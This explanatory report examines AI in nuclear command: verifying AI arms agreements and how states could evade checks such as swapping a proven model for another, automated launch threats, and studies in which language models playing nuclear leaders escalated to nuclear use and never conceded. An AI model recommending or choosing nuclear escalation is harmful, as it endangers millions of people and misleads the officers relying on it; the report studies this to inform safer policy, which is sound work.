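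States could also agree on shared tests, such as how often a system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack. But a good result would only show how one model performed on one set of cases, not that the military had installed the same model or that the cases resembled a real crisis. Publishing the results could also be dangerous. If they revealed that a warning system missed 3 per cent of missiles on a certain path, a rival planning a first strike could choose that path.

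In a demonstration, one state would let another watch its procedures. Observers might attend an exercise in which officers receive a false alarm, see each sensor's reading separately and carry on after someone switches off the AI. This would show that the crew could work that way, but not that they would in a war, or that no other program was advising their commander. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Machine-learning systems are much harder to explain than warhead locks.

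#### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could keep a model's details secret during verification, as the covers did for warheads. A state would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the model. It could then prove that the model with that fingerprint passed an agreed test, without disclosing the model, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses the term "structured transparency" for verification that confirms limits on weapons without disclosing sensitive details.

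Such a proof would answer the secrecy part of Lin's objection. The other part is harder to answer because the proof covers only a model file, not the command system an agreement would apply to. A state could prove that a harmless model had passed every test, then connect a different one to its radars. To rule that out, inspectors would need trusted equipment on the machines actually in use, and evidence that no other machines were doing the same job. The proof also cannot show that the tests were good.

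#### Monitoring computer chips

The most detailed proposals concern the hardware that runs AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing. The table lists six sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues think could eventually provide this confirmation.

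| Source of evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | What the chips have been running | Unsolved technical problems; chips from untrusted suppliers |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that the state has not accounted for | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
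| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence agencies | Violations of any kind, perhaps without the other state's help | Hard for third parties to verify |

States could use the last three fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the others until much more research is done. If each source had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the three human sources together would expose it 66 per cent of the time, and all six would expose it 88 per cent of the time. However, a project run by a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and many spies at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)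 assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

For nuclear risk, the bigger limitation is scale. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. In a hypothetical comparison, 2,000 chips running for 90 days provide 180,000 chip-days of computing. A program that classifies radar tracks might need eight chips for a week, or 56 chip-days, which is over 3,000 times less. A state could also run an existing large commercial model on a few machines in a command post. Monitoring chips could therefore help verify an agreement on the race to superintelligence, but would probably miss the AI in a warning centre.

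Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises proposals by Fujimoto and Benz. They want states to account for the computing they use to develop military AI, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. They also want states to agree on which code, training data and logs to share. These measures would extend verification to smaller projects, but only if states declared all their military computers, which are much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

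### AI as an inspector

Using AI to check on weapons may be more practical than checking on AI itself. Shaw and colleagues list arms control among the opportunities commercial technology offers for nuclear security. Image-recognition software could compare thousands of satellite pictures of silos, submarine ports and bomber bases, and alert analysts to changes. The Federation describes a proposal called "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers without sending inspectors.

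There is some evidence that monitoring from a distance can work. After Russia suspended its cooperation under New START, the United States used intelligence sources to assess whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's warhead limit in 2024. But it concluded only that Russia "may have" exceeded the limit briefly and by a small number. Better software cannot detect the warheads inside a missile from an image that shows only the outside.

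*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that AI and small satellites do not always make arms control easier, because a state can also use the information they provide to spy. A program that counts mobile launchers for a treaty could also help target them. States could reduce this risk by parking their launchers in the open at agreed times and then dispersing them, so that a rival could count them without learning where they hide.

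#### Forged evidence

The more inspectors rely on images and software, the more a cheating state gains by manipulating them. A state could destroy dummy launchers in view of satellites and keep the real ones in tunnels, or use patterns of paint and netting that cause the software to make mistakes. It could also break into the computers that store the images. And AI makes it easier to forge a convincing picture of a violation that never happened.

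A major power would probably not be fooled by a forged photograph of a rival's missile base, because it could check with its own satellites. Smaller states and the public often can't check, and their opinion matters when one government accuses another of cheating. A guilty government could also dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake. The accuser might then have to release its best data to prove the photograph is real, which would show the other side how good the accuser's satellites are and what to hide next time.

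Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring can miss a real violation but never produces a false alarm. If an honest state instead faced a 5 per cent chance each year of a false accusation that others believed, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of facing at least one in ten years. A government that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

The best defence is to compare evidence from satellites with different owners and from different kinds of sensor. Camera makers can also add a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered an image since it was taken. A signature would not expose a dummy launcher, though, because the photograph of it would be unaltered. Treaties could give the accused state a chance to explain before others act, as long as the violation would take months to become dangerous. Violations involving missile production usually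 take that long, but those involving software are much less likely to.

### Restraint without inspections

Lin proposes self-restraint as an alternative to verified limits, which can make a state safer even if its rivals do not follow. Lin favours AI applications where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output and there is a clear standard for judging it.

Russia's conduct after 2023 suggests that agreed limits can outlast inspections. In successive reports, the United States found no large-scale Russian activity above New START's limits during the three years of suspension. This is only modest evidence for unverified promises, because the United States was still watching by satellite and Russia may not have wanted to pay for a larger force. Another article in War on the Rocks, covering a broader range of agreements, concludes that arms control is possible even in tense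 periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. A small breach of a warhead limit, for example, would not let either side disarm the other.

Whether a commitment needs verification depends largely on what a state could gain by secretly breaking it. The table applies this test to several possible commitments.

| Commitment | Gain from secret cheating | Can a rival check? |
|---|---|---|
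| Keep the launch decision in human hands | Small for most governments | Hardly at all |
| Show officers each sensor's result separately | Small | Only through demonstrations |
| Stay out of a rival's command networks | Intelligence, and perhaps an advantage in war | Sometimes, if the rival finds the intrusion |
| Do not use AI to track submarines or mobile launchers | Possibly large | Hardly at all |
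| Limit the largest AI training projects | Possibly very large | Perhaps, if chip monitoring matures |
| Limit missile launchers | Moderate | Yes, mostly by satellite |

States can adopt the first two without verification, because a state that cheated would mainly endanger itself. A ban on tracking submarines would need verification, because cheating could bring a large advantage and no known method would reliably expose it. More research might eventually produce such a method, but quieter submarines and better decoys would protect the threatened state sooner and would not depend on a rival's honesty.

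The case for putting verification first is stronger where there is something to gain by cheating and the evidence is physical. This applies to nuclear weapons and to the very large computing projects that might lead to superintelligence. Counting weapons is much closer to being practical, since the United States and Russia did it for years and satellites can still do part of the job. It would give both governments less reason to fear a first strike, and so less reason to act on a machine's output in the first few minutes, though it would not restrict AI.

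## Why arms controllers, engineers and strategists rank the problems differently

Arms controllers, engineers and strategists often agree on the facts about AI but rank its dangers differently because they are answering different questions. An arms controller may see counting missiles as one of the best protections against a warning computer's mistakes, even though it does nothing to improve the computer. An engineer would rather test the computer, and a strategist would rather make sure that enough weapons survive if it fails. The table simplifies these outlooks, since many specialists combine more than one.

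| | Arms controllers | Engineers | Strategists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Any use of nuclear weapons | A system, or the people using it, failing at a task | A rival that attacks, or gets its way by threats |
| Period | Decades | The working life of one version | A crisis, or the life of a weapon |
| View of deterrence | Fragile, and lucky so far | Usually outside the question | Robust while enough weapons would survive |
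| Usual remedy | Agreed limits and slower launch plans | Testing, backups and narrower tasks | Weapons that can survive an attack |

The period people consider has a large effect on how they rank the problems. Kimball calls nuclear deterrence "uncertain and unsustainable", and Ernest Moniz and Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warn against the "false hope that our luck will hold indefinitely". If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through the past 80 years without one, so the record since 1945 does not refute their warnings. The chance of a war over the next 50 years would be about 40 per cent. A strategist advising on this year's crisis would consider only the 1 per cent, and might accept it if the alternative made an attack more likely.

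The risk may also change as people learn. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, suggested in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first and less so once people understood how to use it. If the chance that it caused a war were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would be only about 2 per cent, however long the system lasted. But if the state replaced the AI every three years, and the risk returned to 1 per cent each time because officers had to learn the new system, the total risk over 50 years would be about 25 per cent.

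Some strategists also see a risk in refusing to use AI for analysis. Leo Keay, who uses language models to simulate wars between nuclear powers, argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that leaders would then have to rely on fewer scenarios and narrower evidence. An arms controller might worry that detailed simulations of limited nuclear war would make such a war look manageable.

### One warning system, three verdicts

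Suppose a state wants to add AI to its missile-warning system to combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on whether the rival's forces are on alert. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to work for the US Joint Staff, considers an upgrade like this in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk from the existing system, which is already partly automated. A strategist would also like the intelligence data, because an alarm is more credible when the rival has just put its submarines to sea, although a false intelligence report would make a false alarm more convincing.

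An engineer would ask for evidence that the new system makes fewer mistakes in crises, when they are most dangerous. Suppose the old system raises 100 false alarms, 90 in peacetime and ten in crises, and the new one halves the peacetime alarms but doubles those in crises. The total falls to 65, but if a peacetime alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch and a crisis alarm has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected number of mistaken launches nearly doubles. Most test data would come from peacetime, so the tests could easily miss the extra crisis alarms.

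An arms controller would ask why an alarm should lead to a decision within minutes at all. If the old system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, the risk is 10 in 100,000 a year. An upgrade that halved the number of alarms would cut that risk to 5 in 100,000. Keeping the old system but giving up launch on warning might cut it to 1 in 100,000.

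The strategist could reply that giving up launch on warning leaves the silos exposed. If exposing them raised the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 9 in 100,000, the change would do more harm than good, assuming the two kinds of war were equally deadly. Nobody can measure either risk that finely, so the choice depends largely on how robust someone thinks deterrence is.

### Sixty specialists in one room

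On 10 February 2026, the Federation and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, met in Washington with more than 60 people from the national security, nuclear and AI fields. The participants disagreed about whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall, and many thought the question was too broad to be useful. They divided the uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research to the transmission of orders. They considered research one of the less risky uses and thought decision support could carry extreme risks.

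Several speakers described a "translation problem" between policymakers and AI developers, who know too little about each other's work. The word "reliable" probably causes confusion. An engineer may use it to mean a low error rate under stated test conditions, whereas a commander also wants the system to work after a nuclear explosion has destroyed half the network.

The participants based their advice on testing on what they called the "spiky" abilities of AI models, which can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one. A general certificate of quality is therefore worth little. They wanted repeated tests for each use, with engineers and operators involved, and more attention to how people and software perform together. The Federation of American Scientists adds that governments should require a new review before tools approved for maintenance or logistics are used for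 more sensitive work.

The outlooks also differ on speed. One panellist argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave people time for diplomacy. In its "AI-first" strategy, the Pentagon treats speed as an advantage, and Long counts faster assessment of a possible attack as a benefit.

Long's essay also shows how hard it is to set a limit on decision support. The American president's book of strike options, the "Black Book", is a paper binder. An official could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The software could next offer information the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

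The specialists at the Federation's 2025 workshop placed planning among the riskier uses of AI. Long puts it among the less risky ones, since American analysts already use machine learning to process the satellite images behind much of the country's military targeting. Using AI this way might even prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Long and the specialists have different harms in mind. Long is thinking mainly of errors in the choice of target, while the specialists were also worried about how a list of options steers the person choosing.

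### Threats that a machine would carry out

Hardly anyone at either meeting wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and the usual view is that leaders do not want this either. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) identify a reason why a leader might want it.

When two states can both retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how such threats could still work. A leader cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but can take steps that make one more likely, and the rival may give way to avoid the shared danger. Schelling compared this strategy, known as brinkmanship, to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other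 has to swerve to avoid a crash.

States can get part of this effect by letting junior officers launch or by keeping missiles on high alert, but a person still has to decide to fire and may refuse. A computer would fire whatever the consequences, unless its programmers had programmed it to take them into account. The Soviet Perimeter system left the decision to a person. It monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, checked whether it could still reach the leadership and, if not, passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned about a state that uses automation to protect a conquest.

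They tested the idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO attacked the invading forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants in the first two experiments each read one version, and members of parliament (MPs) in the third read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

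| Experiment | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief that Russia would use them by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
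| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The February 2024 experiment was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. MPs saw the same softer wording.

These results only partly support the theory, which holds that automated threats make people back down because they are more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs also amounts to only about ten people.

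The public's fear of accidents raises another difficulty. A government that compares expected losses should give in when

chance of nuclear use if it resists − chance if it gives in > loss from giving in ÷ loss from a nuclear strike

In the first experiment, automation raised both chances on the left, by 12 and 13 points. The difference between them hardly changed, so giving in would have provided no more safety than before. Fear of accidents could still be a reason to give in if doing so ended the crisis quickly and Russia then switched the system off.

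*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, included a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to an attack by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the total effect by making the threat explicit, without automating it.

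Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would have to guess, and if it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system existed, a 12-point effect might shrink to about 3 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They call shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use. They think a leader might still do it out of fear that a first strike would kill the leadership, out of fear of losing a fast conventional war, or to rescue a failing campaign with nuclear threats. They also think states would have a reason to bluff about automation, and that rivals would find such claims extremely hard to check because no government would share the source code. But a threat might work even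 if the target thought it was probably a bluff.

According to Long, the governments most likely to be tempted to let AI make nuclear decisions are those with no clear order of succession and little trust between civilian leaders and the armed forces. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it had both problems. A ruler in the same position today might want an AI that imitated his own nuclear decisions to take over after his death.

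Schwartz and Horowitz's remedies draw on more than one of the outlooks. Like strategists, they regard stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection. They also want a binding treaty against automated launch, written into each member's domestic law, even though compliance might be impossible to verify. The experiments add a reason to value pledges of human control, which might restrain a later leader who was losing a war. Russia, the state in the experiments, has made no such pledge.

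### How experts differ between countries

Nationality also affects which problems experts emphasise. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compared opinion in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The study drew on literature surveys by non-governmental experts, confidential workshops and two crisis exercises. It is now useful mainly as history, because AI models and some official positions have changed.

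Experts in all five countries saw value in AI for early warning, intelligence and decision support, and all worried that a rival would adopt it first. They agreed that a human should decide on nuclear use, though Saltini could not tell how far they meant the same thing by this. French officials hardly discussed AI in nuclear forces, partly because doing so could look like a departure from France's settled deterrence policy. They worried more that other nuclear states would rely too much on AI. British officials stressed unethical use by adversaries. Some Russian analysts wanted AI throughout the command structure, and keeping that structure working after an attack was a particular concern in Russia.

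More surprisingly, many players in the exercises went back to traditional systems and ignored the AI when they had too much information. Others trusted its advice mainly when it matched what they already believed, and younger players seemed more willing to trust it. A few games with invited experts can suggest such patterns but cannot show how common they are.

Chinese views have since become easier to follow. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) finds both optimism and alarm among Chinese experts. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and that a state could respond to AI-related threats by strengthening its silos. Other Chinese experts fear that AI could weaken deterrence, help more states get nuclear weapons, or lead to nuclear use. The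 Jamestown Foundation also reports Chinese concern that AI could threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, combines a strategist's confidence in deterrence with an arms controller's remedies. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, expects classic deterrence to keep working as long as states can reliably retaliate. Jiang also wants China and the United States to promise not to attack or corrupt the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and to ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

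According to Jiang, some Chinese experts think a policy of never using nuclear weapons first would address the root of the AI problem, because it simplifies the command system and eases time pressure. But a government could launch on warning and still consider itself to be retaliating, in which case its leaders would have no more time than before. Saltini reports that China's nuclear build-up has made some foreign experts doubt that its no-first-use policy will last.

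"Human control" may also mean different things in Beijing and Washington. Jiang writes that China's aim is to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, and so secure the national leadership's absolute control. Many Western specialists want human control mainly to keep human judgement in the decision. A system that carried out a leader's orders perfectly, and gave nobody a chance to object, could meet the Chinese aim but not the Western one. China's official position has also become vaguer. Saalman notes that a Chinese policy paper of November 2025 returned to promising human control of "relevant weapon systems", whereas the 2024 statement with the United States had named nuclear weapons.

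In India, retired officers call for human oversight and confidence-building measures, but Saalman finds officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all. Russian views are the hardest to establish. Saltini considered Russia even less open than China, and Russia's objection to the 2025 UN resolution was more about where states should discuss the subject than about what they should do. This lack of information is serious because Russia keeps some of its weapons ready to launch within minutes.

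### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Evidence cannot resolve all of this. No experiment can show how much a war in 50 years should count against one next year, or whether it is worth accepting a higher risk of accidents to make a deliberate attack less likely. But four of the disagreements are largely about facts, and the answers would change how people rank the problems:

- Whether people follow AI advice. If trained officers usually catch a wrong recommendation, a human in the loop is a real safeguard, and engineers could approve more uses. If they usually accept it, the case for keeping AI away from warning and planning is much stronger.
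- Whether a state can find its rival's hidden forces. Strategists' confidence in deterrence depends on the answer. Physics and naval exercises can test it, although governments keep most of the results secret.
- How much risk AI adds. Long expects AI to add little to the danger of false alarms, whereas Jiang thinks an AI-triggered nuclear crisis could be an extremely pressing danger. If AI's share is small, longer decision times and safer forces deserve more effort than rules about software.
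- Whether states will make agreements on AI and can check them. Arms controllers' remedies lose much of their value if governments will sign only promises that cost them nothing, or if cheating on the more important ones is easy to hide.

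## Whether AI advice escalates crises and whether people follow it

Bad AI advice can start a nuclear war only if software produces it and people act on it. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. They put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how far the models escalate, and they give people wrong advice on security tasks to see how many follow it.

### Three models in 21 simulated crises

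In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had far more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) and the other had a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

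The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one the strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. One was a return to the positions before the crisis, and eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

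In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. That figure may slightly overstate actual use, because the same level includes threats against cities, which a side can make without firing a weapon. Such threats, or something worse, occurred in 76 per cent of games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower action that a rule simulating accidents raised to full-scale war.

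No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, in about 7 per cent of choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

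Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In its nine games with no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, its median peak escalation level was 175, at which a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. In its 12 games with a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. A model that seems restrained in an ordinary test might therefore give very different advice to officers who have ten minutes to respond to an alarm.

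However, each deadline came with its own story in the prompt. In one, the enemy might launch within hours and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the country's political system. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running every story both with and without a deadline would separate the two.

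### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's games, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths played no part in deciding the winner, so a model that was about to lose had little reason to hold back. Suppose that in a simplified version of the game, victory is worth 1 point, defeat is worth 0, and a last-minute nuclear strike has a 30 per cent chance of turning defeat into victory. The strike is then worth 0.3 points on average, and restraint is worth 0. A real leader would face something closer to a game in which a failed strike leads to a war worth −100 points, which would make the strike worth about −70.

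The accident rule also worked only upwards. Whenever a side chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving it one to three steps up the ladder. A critical LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and points out that even the most aggressive model's actions reached tactical nuclear use or higher at most 11 per cent of the time.

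That figure is compatible with nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. Even at 2 per cent per choice, about 47 per cent of games would. The critic is right that the headline figure makes the models look readier to use nuclear weapons than they were on a typical turn. But a real crisis also involves many decisions, and one nuclear strike may be enough to start a nuclear war.

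The models may also escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also overstate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and usually express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

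### One question at a time

A larger study from August 2026 avoids some of these problems because nobody wins or loses in its scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, contains 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern joining arms control agreements, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and building nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

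The benchmark has no correct answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the order of the actions each time and measured how often a model picked either of the two nuclear actions, giving every scenario equal weight.

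That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended no escalation most often (58 per cent) but also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent).

| | Payne's simulation | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
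|---|---|---|
| Models | Three | Eight |
| Task | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Recommend one action, once |
| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Reward for escalating | Territory | None |
| Nuclear use | In up to 95% of games | In under 2% of answers about escalation |
| Mildest behaviour | Return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices | No escalation, in up to 58% of answers |

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear action in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and five staff officers each ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will receive that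 recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one.

The country affected the share of nuclear recommendations more than the added sentences did, which warned that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. The added sentences raised the share by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and did not significantly lower it for any.

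In an earlier wargame study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

### What a simulated leader cannot show

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide information about models rather than about how people behave in a nuclear crisis, because a model has no family in the target area and nothing happens to it if a simulated city is destroyed. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what leaders will do, but a weaker one to using them to study AI advisers, since a real adviser would also be a model with nothing at stake.

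For that purpose, the lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. Nobody has put the benchmark's scenarios to a large group of officers or diplomats, so it is unclear whether recommending a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers is unusually aggressive. The answer options also affect the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19 per cent of their answers about escalation, usually to combine actions or attach conditions. On arms control they picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Some of the models' apparent opposition to arms control may therefore come from having to answer yes or no.

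Neither study includes a real chain of command. In practice, a model might draft a paragraph for a staff officer, who would edit it and pass it to a superior. The superior might question it before it reached a national leader. Each person could remove bad advice or make it look more authoritative. An armed force would also give the model its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its answers. Newer versions have since replaced the models in both studies.

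The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a military system would recommend nuclear use. They are much better evidence that advice can change with the model, the wording, the deadline and chance. A leader who saw only one answer could not notice this variation.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, reports the experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear alarm. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

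In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI and 9.1 per cent of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

These percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The increase of about 23 percentage points with a reliable AI therefore comes from only a few people, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 41 points. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary trust in an adviser rather than automation bias.

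*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a larger study of future army officers, found less of a problem. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

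In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

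Military education may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also had less need of advice because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they got 77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. What they were told about the adviser's testing mattered more. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible, but a certificate of reliability could also make people more likely to follow a system on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

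Ignoring good advice can be deadly too. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change.

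### Practice, knowledge and trust

Knowing more about AI probably reduces over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) gave the same aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that over-reliance was highest at low levels of AI knowledge. This fits Horowitz's view that AI in nuclear command could become less destabilising as people learn to use it.

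But experience with a system that rarely fails can have the opposite effect. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Tao's results fit this pattern, since seeing one failure brought the launch rate back to about the level of the group without AI. Trainers could therefore show officers realistic failures from time to time, but they would have to check that the officers did not start to dismiss real warnings.

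Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on work that resembled their own, as did three of the nine, which found much weaker bias than the other six. Many of those six used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

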